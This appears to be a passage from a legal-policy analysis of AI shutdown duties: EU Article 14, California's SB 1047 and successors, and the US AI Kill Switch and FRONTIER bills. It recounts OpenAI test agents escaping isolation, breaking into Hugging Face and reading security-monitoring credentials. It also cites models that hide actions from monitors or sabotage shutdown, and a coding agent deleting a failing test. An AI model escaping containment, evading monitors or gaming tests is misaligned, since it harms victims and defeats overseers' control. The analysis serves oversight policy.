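Even here, the safe state takes some thought. When the recruiter stops the tool, 150 applications may be waiting for a score. If the chain's software automatically rejects any application without a score by Friday, it will reject all 150 because she stopped the tool. A safe halt would pass them to a human recruiter and suspend the deadline. The supplier can build that in quite cheaply if it plans for it before the sale.

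### The electricity agent

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, lists three conditions that must all hold for an agent operating the electricity company's network to be high-risk under the Annex III rule. The agent must be intended as a safety component, it must concern the management and operation of infrastructure such as the electricity supply, and the deployer must be a company that its government has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. If a small regional company without that designation ran the same agent, the rule would not require a stop button.

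Deployers do not have to tell their suppliers whether they have the designation, and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents. A supplier may therefore not learn that its product needs an Article 14 stop until a customer demands one.

Whether the agent is a safety component depends on what it does. The European Commission would exclude a system that forecasts demand while other equipment handles safety. It would also exclude one that warns the control room of a coming outage, partly because the system does not act by itself and the operator decides what to do. It would even exclude a system that forecasts grid imbalances, although bad forecasts could affect grid stability, because it considers the link to any harm indirect.

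The control-room agent forecasts demand too, but it also opens and closes switches. If it reconnected a line that a crew was repairing, it could kill someone. Under the Omnibus's revised definition, a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety is a safety component, even if nobody designed it as a safeguard, so the agent probably qualifies if the company is a critical entity. A vendor that wanted to avoid the rules would presumably call the agent an optimisation tool, and the regulator would have to judge it by the switches it controls.

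Assume that Article 14 does apply. A storm has brought down a power line, and the agent has isolated the damage. It is about to reconnect a hospital by another route when the engineer sees that it has underestimated the load on that route. If her stop button freezes everything, the hospital stays on its emergency generator. If the button lets the agent finish the sequence first, that route may overload and more customers may lose power. No fixed rule for what the button does would be safe in every such case.

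A better design would block new commands from the agent, leave the switches where they are and show the engineer which steps remain. The network's automatic protection, which does not depend on the agent, would keep working. The engineer could then reconnect the hospital by a third route. This design clearly complies with the narrow reading of "safe state", but it complies with the broad reading only if the network can stay as it is until she has finished. Sometimes it would be better for her to intervene, which point (e) also covers, by forbidding the agent to touch the overloaded line while it continues to manage the rest of the network.

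The vendor cannot work all this out for every network its agent might run on. It will probably put the general procedure in the instructions, as Article 14 allows, and leave the electricity company's engineers to decide which switch positions are safe to hold and for how long.

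## California's full-shutdown duty: the 2024 veto and the 2026 revival

A plan for safely stopping one agent does not cover other customers who use the same model. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to stop the model itself. The legislature passed the bill on 28 and 29 August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill's wording still matters because it probably sets out the most detailed shutdown duty for developers that any legislature has passed, and whoever drafts California's next one is likely to start from it.

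### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The developer would make a reasonable estimate of the cost, using the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

The $100 million cost threshold meant that the bill would have covered fewer models of a given size as computing became cheaper. Suppose a training run just above 10^26 operations needs 70 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour the run costs $140 million and the shutdown duty applies, but if the price falls to $1 an hour, the same run costs $70 million and the duty no longer applies. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the threshold for operations, but the cost threshold would have been adjusted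 only for inflation.

A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning that it trained the model further, could also become a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The repair contractor in the example, who trained a small model on old fault reports, is far below these thresholds.

Lesser changes produced a "covered model derivative". The bill listed plain copies, copies combined with other software, copies modified in ways other than fine-tuning, and some fine-tuned copies. The drafters seem to have made a mistake with the last group, which included a copy only if the fine-tuning stayed within 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out a copy fine-tuned for $5,000, although cheap fine-tuning is very common. A court might still have counted such a copy, because copies combined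 with other software were covered anyway and few copies run entirely alone. But the shutdown duty depended on the term, so the wording left developers a loophole.

### What the developer had to be able to stop

A developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. The California Legislature defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of the model, the operation of the model where the developer controlled it, and the operation of all derivatives the developer controlled.

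SB 1047 was right to cover training, because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. The agents that attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026 had broken out of test environments. SB 1047 would have required their developers to have a working shutdown procedure before training the models.

The bill required operation to stop but did not mention deleting the weights. It also left "promptly" undefined, so it set no time limit. Taking the hosted copy offline within ten minutes would surely have been prompt, but a two-day search for the cloud company's machines running the licensed copies would have been much harder to defend.

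That assumes the developer controlled the licensed copies, and the bill did not define control either. A developer arguably controls a copy if the contract lets it withdraw the model at any time, but not if the cloud company alone decides what runs in its data centre. The bill would therefore have given developers an incentive to sign away their right to switch copies off, since doing so could shrink their duty. A better clause would have required developers to keep that right in their contracts.

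The required capability was also rather blunt, because SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to perform a full shutdown but not a partial one. The drafters knew that a partial shutdown was possible, since the text mentions shutting down "particular covered model derivatives". The bill would not have given Anthropic the finer control that it lacked in June 2026.

### Deciding to use it

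A shutdown capability is of little use if nobody knows when to use it, as Knight Capital's staff discovered. The California Legislature's bill therefore required a written safety protocol detailing the conditions for a full shutdown, but it let each developer choose those conditions. A cautious developer might have promised to stop the model whenever two customers reported that it was endangering life, while a less cautious one might have waited for a unanimous board vote.

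The bill did, however, require the developer to ensure that the protocol was "implemented as written" and to put senior staff in charge of this. A developer that kept the model running after the protocol's shutdown conditions were met would have broken the law. Developers could have tried to avoid this by writing vague or extreme conditions. The bill discouraged vague conditions by requiring the protocol to state its requirements objectively, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. A general duty of reasonable care might have ruled out extreme ones.

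The developer also had to publish the protocol, but could redact it to protect public safety, trade secrets and confidential information. The electricity company could therefore have read some of it before buying. The conditions for a shutdown might have been redacted, though, because a developer could argue that publishing them would help an attacker trigger one. The Attorney General could ask for the full text.

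When carrying out a full shutdown, the developer had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This is much weaker than the EU's requirement that a system halt in a safe state, because a developer could consider the risk and still decide that the shutdown was worth it. California's rule may be more realistic, though, for a company with thousands of unrelated customers, because no developer can design a safe state for each of them.

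The drafting had two weaknesses, though. First, the duty applied "when enacting" the shutdown, but the shutdown clause did not require the developer to keep a list of which customers ran critical infrastructure. If the control-room engineer reports that the agent is opening the wrong switches, and calls from other customers suggest that the fault is general, the developer can weigh the effect on power networks only if it already knows which customers run them. Second, the bill defined critical infrastructure by the effect of its loss "in the state". If the electricity company served Nevada, the developer would have had no duty under this clause to consider its substations.

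Under SB 1047, the developer alone decided whether to order a shutdown in the first hours of an emergency. The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke the law, but the bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown.

### What an inspector would have seen

Developers would have shown compliance mostly through documents. From January 2026, each developer would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it was meeting its duties. It would also have had to review the protocol annually and publish any important change within 30 days.

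The duty did not require the developer to rehearse a shutdown, even on a small group of servers. An auditor could have confirmed that a shutdown procedure existed and might have asked to see it work, but one who checked only the paperwork could easily have missed a switch that had stopped working. An independent auditor is still better than a company assessing itself, as Knight did.

Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General. These included the theft or escape of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Critical harms were mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain attacks or crimes, or comparably grave harms. The definition of full shutdown did not cover an escaped copy unless the developer still controlled it in some way. A developer might therefore have had to report a copy on a rented server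 abroad without needing any means of stopping it. That limit is defensible because nobody can promise to stop a copy they cannot find, but the term "full shutdown" overstates what the bill required.

### The objection about open weights

The phrase "controlled by a developer" came out of a dispute over the bill's original wording. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, a full shutdown covered all copies and derivatives of a model on computers and storage devices, including rented ones, in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The drafters may have meant the developer, but "a person" could also be read as anyone who had downloaded the model. On that reading, publishing a covered model's weights would have been illegal in practice, because no developer could guarantee to stop every downloaded copy. Later amendments removed that wording, and the final text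 limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, raised the same objection after the early draft had been superseded. She argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the kill switch would devastate open-source development because programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if they feared that somebody might delete it.

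A Brookings Institution commentary replied in September 2024 that the bill did not require this. Once the repair contractor is running a downloaded copy of the small model in the depot, the developer no longer controls it. The developer therefore does not need a hidden way to switch it off, and the contractor can keep using it after a full shutdown. The bill also did not require anyone to delete weights. This reply seems right given the bill's final wording.

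Open-weight developers had a better case against other parts of the bill. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers would have had to test for this risk and explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing a model's safeguards. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for such changes and undo them, but one that publishes the weights has to predict what strangers will do with them. These requirements might well have discouraged some releases even without a shutdown clause.

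Under the narrower definition, though, a developer that published the full weights of a dangerous model would have complied with the shutdown duty as long as it could stop its own servers, even if most people were running the model elsewhere. Legislators could have closed that gap only by restricting the release of weights, which is what the objectors feared.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom's veto message of 29 September 2024 did not mention the shutdown clause. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, which he argued could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI* reports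 that he found the bill too stringent and restrictive.

The point about small models applies to a shutdown duty as much as to the rest of the bill. If the agent in the control room ran on a model that cost $60 million to train, SB 1047 would not have helped anyone stop it. This supports lowering the threshold, but it hardly justifies having no duty for the largest models.

His point about use applies less well here because the hypothetical developer's model may be writing birthday poems for one customer and controlling substations for another, and a fault in the weights affects both. The developer needs to be able to stop the whole model, whatever most people use it for.

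### SB 53 and the disclosure that disappeared

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to help California develop workable rules. Their 52-page report, published in June 2025, warned of severe and possibly irreversible harms from powerful AI. According to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, the report supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch.

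In July 2025 an Assembly committee proposed a shutdown disclosure for SB 53, but it apparently did not survive into the enacted law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises the law as requiring published safety frameworks, catastrophic risk assessments, transparency reports and an incident reporting system. The summary does not mention shutting down a model.

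By then, the bill's supporters had made several concessions to its opponents. According to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust parts of the law by regulation. A shutdown disclosure would probably not have cost developers more than those audits, though it might have embarrassed some of them.

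Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, says the law mainly requires public reporting on what systems can do, their intended uses, risks and safety incidents. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down in an emergency, though a developer could choose to explain in its safety framework how it would do so.

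Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the Attorney General can seek penalties if they break the law. The California Legislature's enacted text exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The electricity company could therefore be running its agent on a model whose developer had already reported a loss of control, without the engineer hearing about it from the developer or the state.

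### The September 2026 order

Newsom returned to the subject after the summer's rogue-agent incidents. On 18 September 2026, he signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which refers to agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases "undetected for months". The order is in force but imposes no shutdown duty on developers. Newsom directed the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and the Office of Emergency Services, then give him recommendations by 16 November.

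One of the subjects was a requirement to create a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most capable ones. Newsom wanted independent verification organisations, outside assessors covered by a law California had just passed, to check "on an ongoing basis" that the switch worked. This went further than SB 1047, which would have required the capability before training and then relied on a yearly audit of the developer's general compliance. A switch might stop working between yearly audits because the developer has moved the model to new data centres or signed a contract with another cloud company.

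He also asked about the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of these ideas, which is the right way to begin, although the agency had less than nine weeks to find out. Other recommendations were to cover placing assessors permanently inside the laboratories and making companies report more kinds of loss-of-control incidents. These also bear on shutdown, because being able to stop an agent in ten minutes rather than ten hours makes little difference if nobody notices for months that it is attacking other companies.

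The order is hard to reconcile with the veto. In 2024 Newsom objected to rules that singled out the largest models, and in 2026 he asked for a kill switch on frontier models, which are largely the same ones. Kuang reported that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. Most likely, Newsom gave more weight to the risk after seeing the incidents, and it would be unfair to criticize him for that.

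### The November 2026 recommendations

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its four outside advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The report's recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature enacts them.

According to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies should have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols to shut down their models if needed", and the state should have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), reprinted from the news site CalMatters, describes the first proposal as requiring developers of large AI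 systems to demonstrate that they can shut down models in emergencies.

These proposals would fill two gaps in SB 1047. They would require a developer to show that its shutdown capability works, whereas the vetoed bill required only that it have one. They would also let someone else order a shutdown if the developer refused to act. The two changes belong together because a company can carry out such an order only if its shutdown capability works.

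The trigger for an order is less clear. The governor's office refers only to an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026), described a plan to let officials intervene once they determined that a model was at risk of going rogue.

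If an official can step in only after the company refuses, the official has to ask it to act and decide how long to wait before treating silence as a refusal. That could take too long, since Knight's router did most of its damage in 45 minutes. If a risk is enough to justify stepping in, the official can act sooner but will sometimes switch off a model that was doing no harm, along with every service that depends on it. The company should usually have the first chance to stop its system in an orderly way, because it knows the system much better than the official does. The best rule is probably a short fixed deadline for the company to respond, with an exception for cases where people are already in danger.

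Officials also have to learn of the emergency. The experts recommended cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which would be a big improvement but still far too slow if an agent is already opening switches. In the worst cases, the state would presumably hear from a victim or the news before it received the developer's report.

A bill would also have to settle which copies the duty covers. "Their models" could mean only the copies on the developer's own servers, or it could include those that a cloud company runs under licence. If legislators borrowed SB 1047's wording, they would get the same uncertainty about what counts as control, and the duty would again exclude downloaded and stolen copies. They should also reconsider its definition of critical infrastructure, because a shutdown ordered by an official in Sacramento would also cut off customers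 in Nevada and Norway, and under the old definition nobody would have to consider the effect on them.

Some of the other recommendations address the objection that Newsom raised in 2024. The governor wants baseline safety standards for all AI companies, not just the largest, although the duty to demonstrate a shutdown apparently applies to developers of large systems. The state would also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap could restrict work on future models, whereas an order to stop an existing model would not.

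### Reactions and the new legislature

Anthropic cautiously welcomed the report. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, was encouraged that the report moved the conversation forward on issues such as the independent evaluation of models, according to Lost Coast Outpost. That response supports outside testing but does not commit the company to accepting a state order to switch Claude off.

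Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, will decide whether to sign a shutdown law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports his pledge to move quickly on legislation. In a written statement quoted by Lost Coast Outpost, Becerra promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". This makes another veto unlikely, though "authority" suggests that he is thinking mainly of the state's power to order a shutdown. He would also need a bill that requires companies to be able to carry out such an order.

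Legislators can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. As of early December, California's shutdown duty is therefore still a recommendation, and a developer there can lawfully run a frontier model without a tested way to stop it.

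## The US bill to let Homeland Security order a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is a pending bill that would put into federal law both the shutdown duty and the shutdown power that California's advisers recommended in November. The introduced text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, is fifteen pages long, and parts of it differ from what its sponsors have said about it.

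### Which companies it covers

There are two tests, one for the system and one for the company. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US market prices for cloud computing, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. The company must offer the system to others, for example as an online service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

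The bill can apply to a company that operates the system, or a product that incorporates it, even if the company did not develop the system. The cloud company that runs the licensed copy in the electricity example could therefore have its own duty to be able to stop that copy. This avoids some of the arguments SB 1047 would have caused about who "controls" a copy.

The revenue test works badly for new models because, read literally, it counts only what the company earned from that particular technology in the previous year. A model launched in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer might not have to be able to stop it until January 2028. That gap would include the model's first months, when people know least about how it behaves. The drafters probably meant revenue from large AI systems in general. The department could clarify this when it updates both definitions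 by rule, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would do the work, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### What a covered company would have to do

The department would also have 90 days to write rules requiring each company to be able to stop inference, terminate users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill does not define "shutdown", but the term may be meant to include the software around the model, since otherwise it would add little to stopping inference. Companies would also have to be able to suspend any user or pattern of use that they or the Secretary identify as risky. This is close to the finer control that Anthropic lacked in June, but it would not help a company work out whether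 an account's owner is a foreign national.

While writing the rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to ask for milder measures too, such as slowing a system down. It would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but not until 180 days after enactment. Companies could be subject to the rules for three months before they saw those standards.

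A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it, the same time California's SB 53 normally allows.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
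- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, described the last of these as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill's definition is broader because it does not require risk. It gives serious cases, such as a system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, only as examples. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal too. The bill's threshold for misbehaviour is therefore very low, although its threshold for harm is high.

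In every case, though, something must already have happened before Homeland Security can order a shutdown. The sponsors described the bill differently. The press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu refers to shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", and one supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the government could act when a deployed system posed a credible risk. The bill uses the words "credible risk" only in the part about which tools companies should keep.

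Suppose the developer's own testers discover that the control-room model will open every switch it can reach if a sensor returns a certain unusual reading. Dozens of electricity companies use the model, but none has seen that reading yet. The Secretary could not order the developer to do anything, because the model has misbehaved only in a test. Even if the developer was slow to act, the Secretary would have to wait until a sensor at one of the companies returned that reading and the model opened the switches.

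This gap is smaller than it looks, since most kinds of covered incident don't require that anyone was hurt. If the same model had concealed something from a monitor a week earlier, the Secretary could step in before the first blackout. But the bill does not cover a model that is dangerous only because of what people can do with it. The sponsors claim it addresses the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. According to Roll Call, that order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which could then find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Nobody has described an incident outside testing that would have let Homeland Security issue the same order.

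### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need either to agree. The action ordered must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. That limit is sensible, but it does not cover the consequences of the shutdown. The Secretary has no express duty to consider critical infrastructure when ordering a shutdown, although CISA must consider it when writing the rules.

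If the order tells a developer to stop inference for a model used in a control room, the developer must, as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and telemetry, notify operators and users of the order and how it may affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The developer doesn't have to take any of these steps before the shutdown, so an engineer in the control room may see on her screen that the model has stopped before she receives the notice.

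The department must then verify that the company has obeyed the order, through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. This is a strength of the bill, because the government would not have to rely on the company's own account. The Secretary must also report the incident and the order to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

The developer has until noon on Wednesday to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide. The petition fails if the Secretary has not answered by the end of the following Monday. Because the Secretary is reviewing their own order, this step is mainly useful for correcting obvious mistakes.

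The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order, without first petitioning the Secretary. The bill does not prevent the court from suspending the order while it hears the case, but it does not require the court to expedite its review. Only the company that received the order has these rights. The electricity company receives only a notice, though it may have more to lose from the shutdown than the developer.

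### What it costs to refuse

Companies that break the rules would face civil penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the higher penalty is about 15% of its daily revenue of $137 million. If an order stopped most of its business, the developer would lose far more revenue by obeying than it would pay in penalties for refusing. Obeying would save some computing costs, but the developer would still be paying for its data centres. For a company whose annual revenue only just meets the $500 million threshold, the same penalty is nearly fifteen times its daily revenue.

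The penalty is therefore weakest against the companies with the most customers. A percentage of revenue would work better.

The bill's other sanction is probably more important. The department can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can sue in federal court, and few large companies would openly defy a judge. However, a lawsuit takes time, and so does imposing a penalty, because the department must first give the company notice and a chance for a hearing.

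The bill also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The drafters presumably had minor slips in mind, but a developer that receives a shutdown order and finds that its shutdown tool does not work could argue that this is a technical defect and that it has a month to fix it. A court might well reject that argument, but Congress should rule it out in a law about emergency shutdowns.

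### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

An incident during OpenAI's own testing made the bill seem urgent. The company was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to be isolated from the internet. They got out, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, mostly because they were looking for the answers to their test.

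Many of them did not need to, because they had already found the right answer. They wrongly believed they were also scored on how they had reached it, so they kept going for days without improving their scores.

One warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service without understanding what the earlier signs meant, and the cybersecurity tests resumed.

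By 8 July the agents had internet access again, and within a few days they had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company began stopping the test runs that day, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

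Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company later deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, according to updates to its original statement (OpenAI, 2026). A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

### Why the bill would probably not have applied

Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Their press release presents it as a response, but the text is stamped 13 July, before either company had announced anything. The incident gave the sponsors a powerful argument for the bill but apparently didn't influence its wording, which may explain why the bill fits the incident so badly.

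A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and as Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the breach began inside a test of this kind. The bill may therefore not cover it. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents were inside another company's servers. But the breach could still count as "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. That term presumably includes testing outside a controlled environment, since red-teaming is the kind done inside one. The agents were also still working on their test questions throughout the breach, which supports treating it as part of the test.

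The research model raises a second problem because OpenAI did not offer it to anyone and earned nothing from it. Broadband Breakfast interprets the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. One could argue that OpenAI's commercial products bring the company under the bill, and that it must then be able to stop every system it owns that cost enough to develop. The wording barely permits this reading, so a company resisting an order would have a good case. GPT-5.6 Sol was not a pre-release model, so the second problem might not have arisen for its part in the breach, but the first would have.

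Even if the bill had applied, it might have changed little. OpenAI stopped the runs without an order once it understood what was happening. It also told the public within two days of its security alert, much sooner than the 15 days the bill allows. The time to stop the evaluation was in June, when the decision belonged to the staff on call and no official knew it was needed.

The testing exclusion affects more than this one case. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) adds the UK's AI Security Institute to the organisations that disclosed serious containment failures that summer. In August, Lieu argued that the bill had to pass within the year, citing unauthorised hacks that advanced models were already carrying out (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill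 needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill would exclude most of the known hacks of this kind.

Some exclusion for testing makes sense, because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and companies would have an incentive to test less if they had to report an incident every time they succeeded. But the exclusion only needs to cover behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment. It doesn't need to cover an agent that breaks into another company, since the break-in affects the victim just as it would outside a test.

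### Should an official have this power?

The best argument for letting the government order a shutdown is that AI companies have the wrong incentives. A company loses revenue as soon as it switches off a popular model, while much of the harm from leaving it on falls on other people. An official does not have that conflict of interest and can draw on intelligence the company never sees. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, supports the bill because he thinks the government must be able to shut down AIs that threaten national security. He regards the bill as only a first step.

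Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that a shutdown capability is good for business. He compares it to brakes, which let cars go fast, and expects developers who have it to win customers in riskier markets. That may be true of hospitals and electricity companies, but if it were true in general, developers would hardly need a law to make them build the capability.

Another argument for the bill is that Washington already has a shutdown power and uses it without clear rules. Small Wars Journal summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that no coherent legal framework governs when the government may act against a frontier model, or by what standard. A statute with a defined trigger and a right of appeal would be better than relying on export controls, but the Kill Switch Act would not replace them. If the Secretary of Homeland Security could not find that a covered incident had occurred, the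 Commerce Department could still try to use export controls, as it did in June.

An opposing op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), treats the idea as inspired by science fiction. It opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. This scenario is less far-fetched than the op-ed implies, since in July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read credentials for its security monitoring tool. The scenario does show a limit of shutdown orders, because a company that has lost control of its servers cannot obey one. But that is a better reason to keep the shutdown mechanism out of the agents' reach than to have no mechanism.

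The bill only partly addresses Klaassen and Frazier's complaints. It makes clear that the Secretary of Homeland Security, a political appointee whom the President can dismiss, would decide on a shutdown. But what the Secretary could shut down depends partly on an undefined term, and when a shutdown would be justified depends on the very broad definition of a loss-of-control scenario.

That breadth makes political abuse a realistic worry. Every widely used model sometimes does things that nobody intended. A Secretary who wanted to put pressure on a company, perhaps because its chatbot was giving unflattering answers about the President, could probably find an incident that met the definition. The order would take effect at once, so the company could lose weeks of business even if the D.C. Circuit later struck the order down. The threat of an order might be enough to make the company change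 the chatbot's answers.

The Secretary could also act against individual users. After a covered incident, an order may include any of the four required actions, one of which is suspending an account that the Secretary has identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. The account could belong to a criminal or a newspaper, and the bill gives its owner no right to appeal.

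The Secretary must consult two other officials, keep the order proportionate and report to Congress, and the company can challenge the order in court. But the two officials also serve the President, and the Secretary does not have to give the company written reasons, set an end date or say what would get the order lifted. The bill could easily require all three, and none would delay a genuine emergency shutdown by more than a few minutes.

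Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that other governments have become wary of Washington's apparent control over models used around the world. It also cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch". If the electricity company were in Norway, an order from Homeland Security could stop its agent just as quickly, and the Norwegian government would have no say.

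### A rival bill with more checks

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, and it is also pending. It mainly covers transparency and outside assessment of frontier developers, but it would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power, with a different trigger and far more procedure than the power in the Kill Switch Act.

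| | Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Models used only inside the company | Probably outside the bill | Covered |
| How long an order lasts | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days, renewable on new findings |
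| Review by the department | Petition, decided within 5 days | Hearing, decided within 30 days, where the Secretary must justify the order |
| Review by a court | Available at once | Generally only after a final order |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

The FRONTIER Act's trigger is closer to what Lieu's office described, because the Secretary would not have to wait for an incident. It would also have fit the Hugging Face case better, because it covers internal use and does not exclude danger that emerges in a test. But the threshold is high. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The agents that broke into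 Hugging Face did nothing on that scale, though an official might have feared that they would.

Its checks are mostly better too. An order must identify what makes the model dangerous and state the conditions for lifting the restrictions. But a developer without a constitutional claim could spend up to 45 days under a provisional order before any court could review it, so the Kill Switch Act is fairer on that point.

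The summary does not list a duty to maintain shutdown tools, so the Secretary of Commerce might order a company to stop a model when the company has no means of doing so. Combining the two bills could fix this, but they conflict as drafted. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to the section containing that procedure, and the Kill Switch Act does not.

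If Congress passed both bills unchanged, Homeland Security could perhaps still order a shutdown over a lesser incident, such as a model hiding something from a monitor. But if the department ordered one because thousands of people were in imminent danger, the developer could argue that the order was unenforceable. Adding one sentence to either bill would fix this.

### What the states could still require

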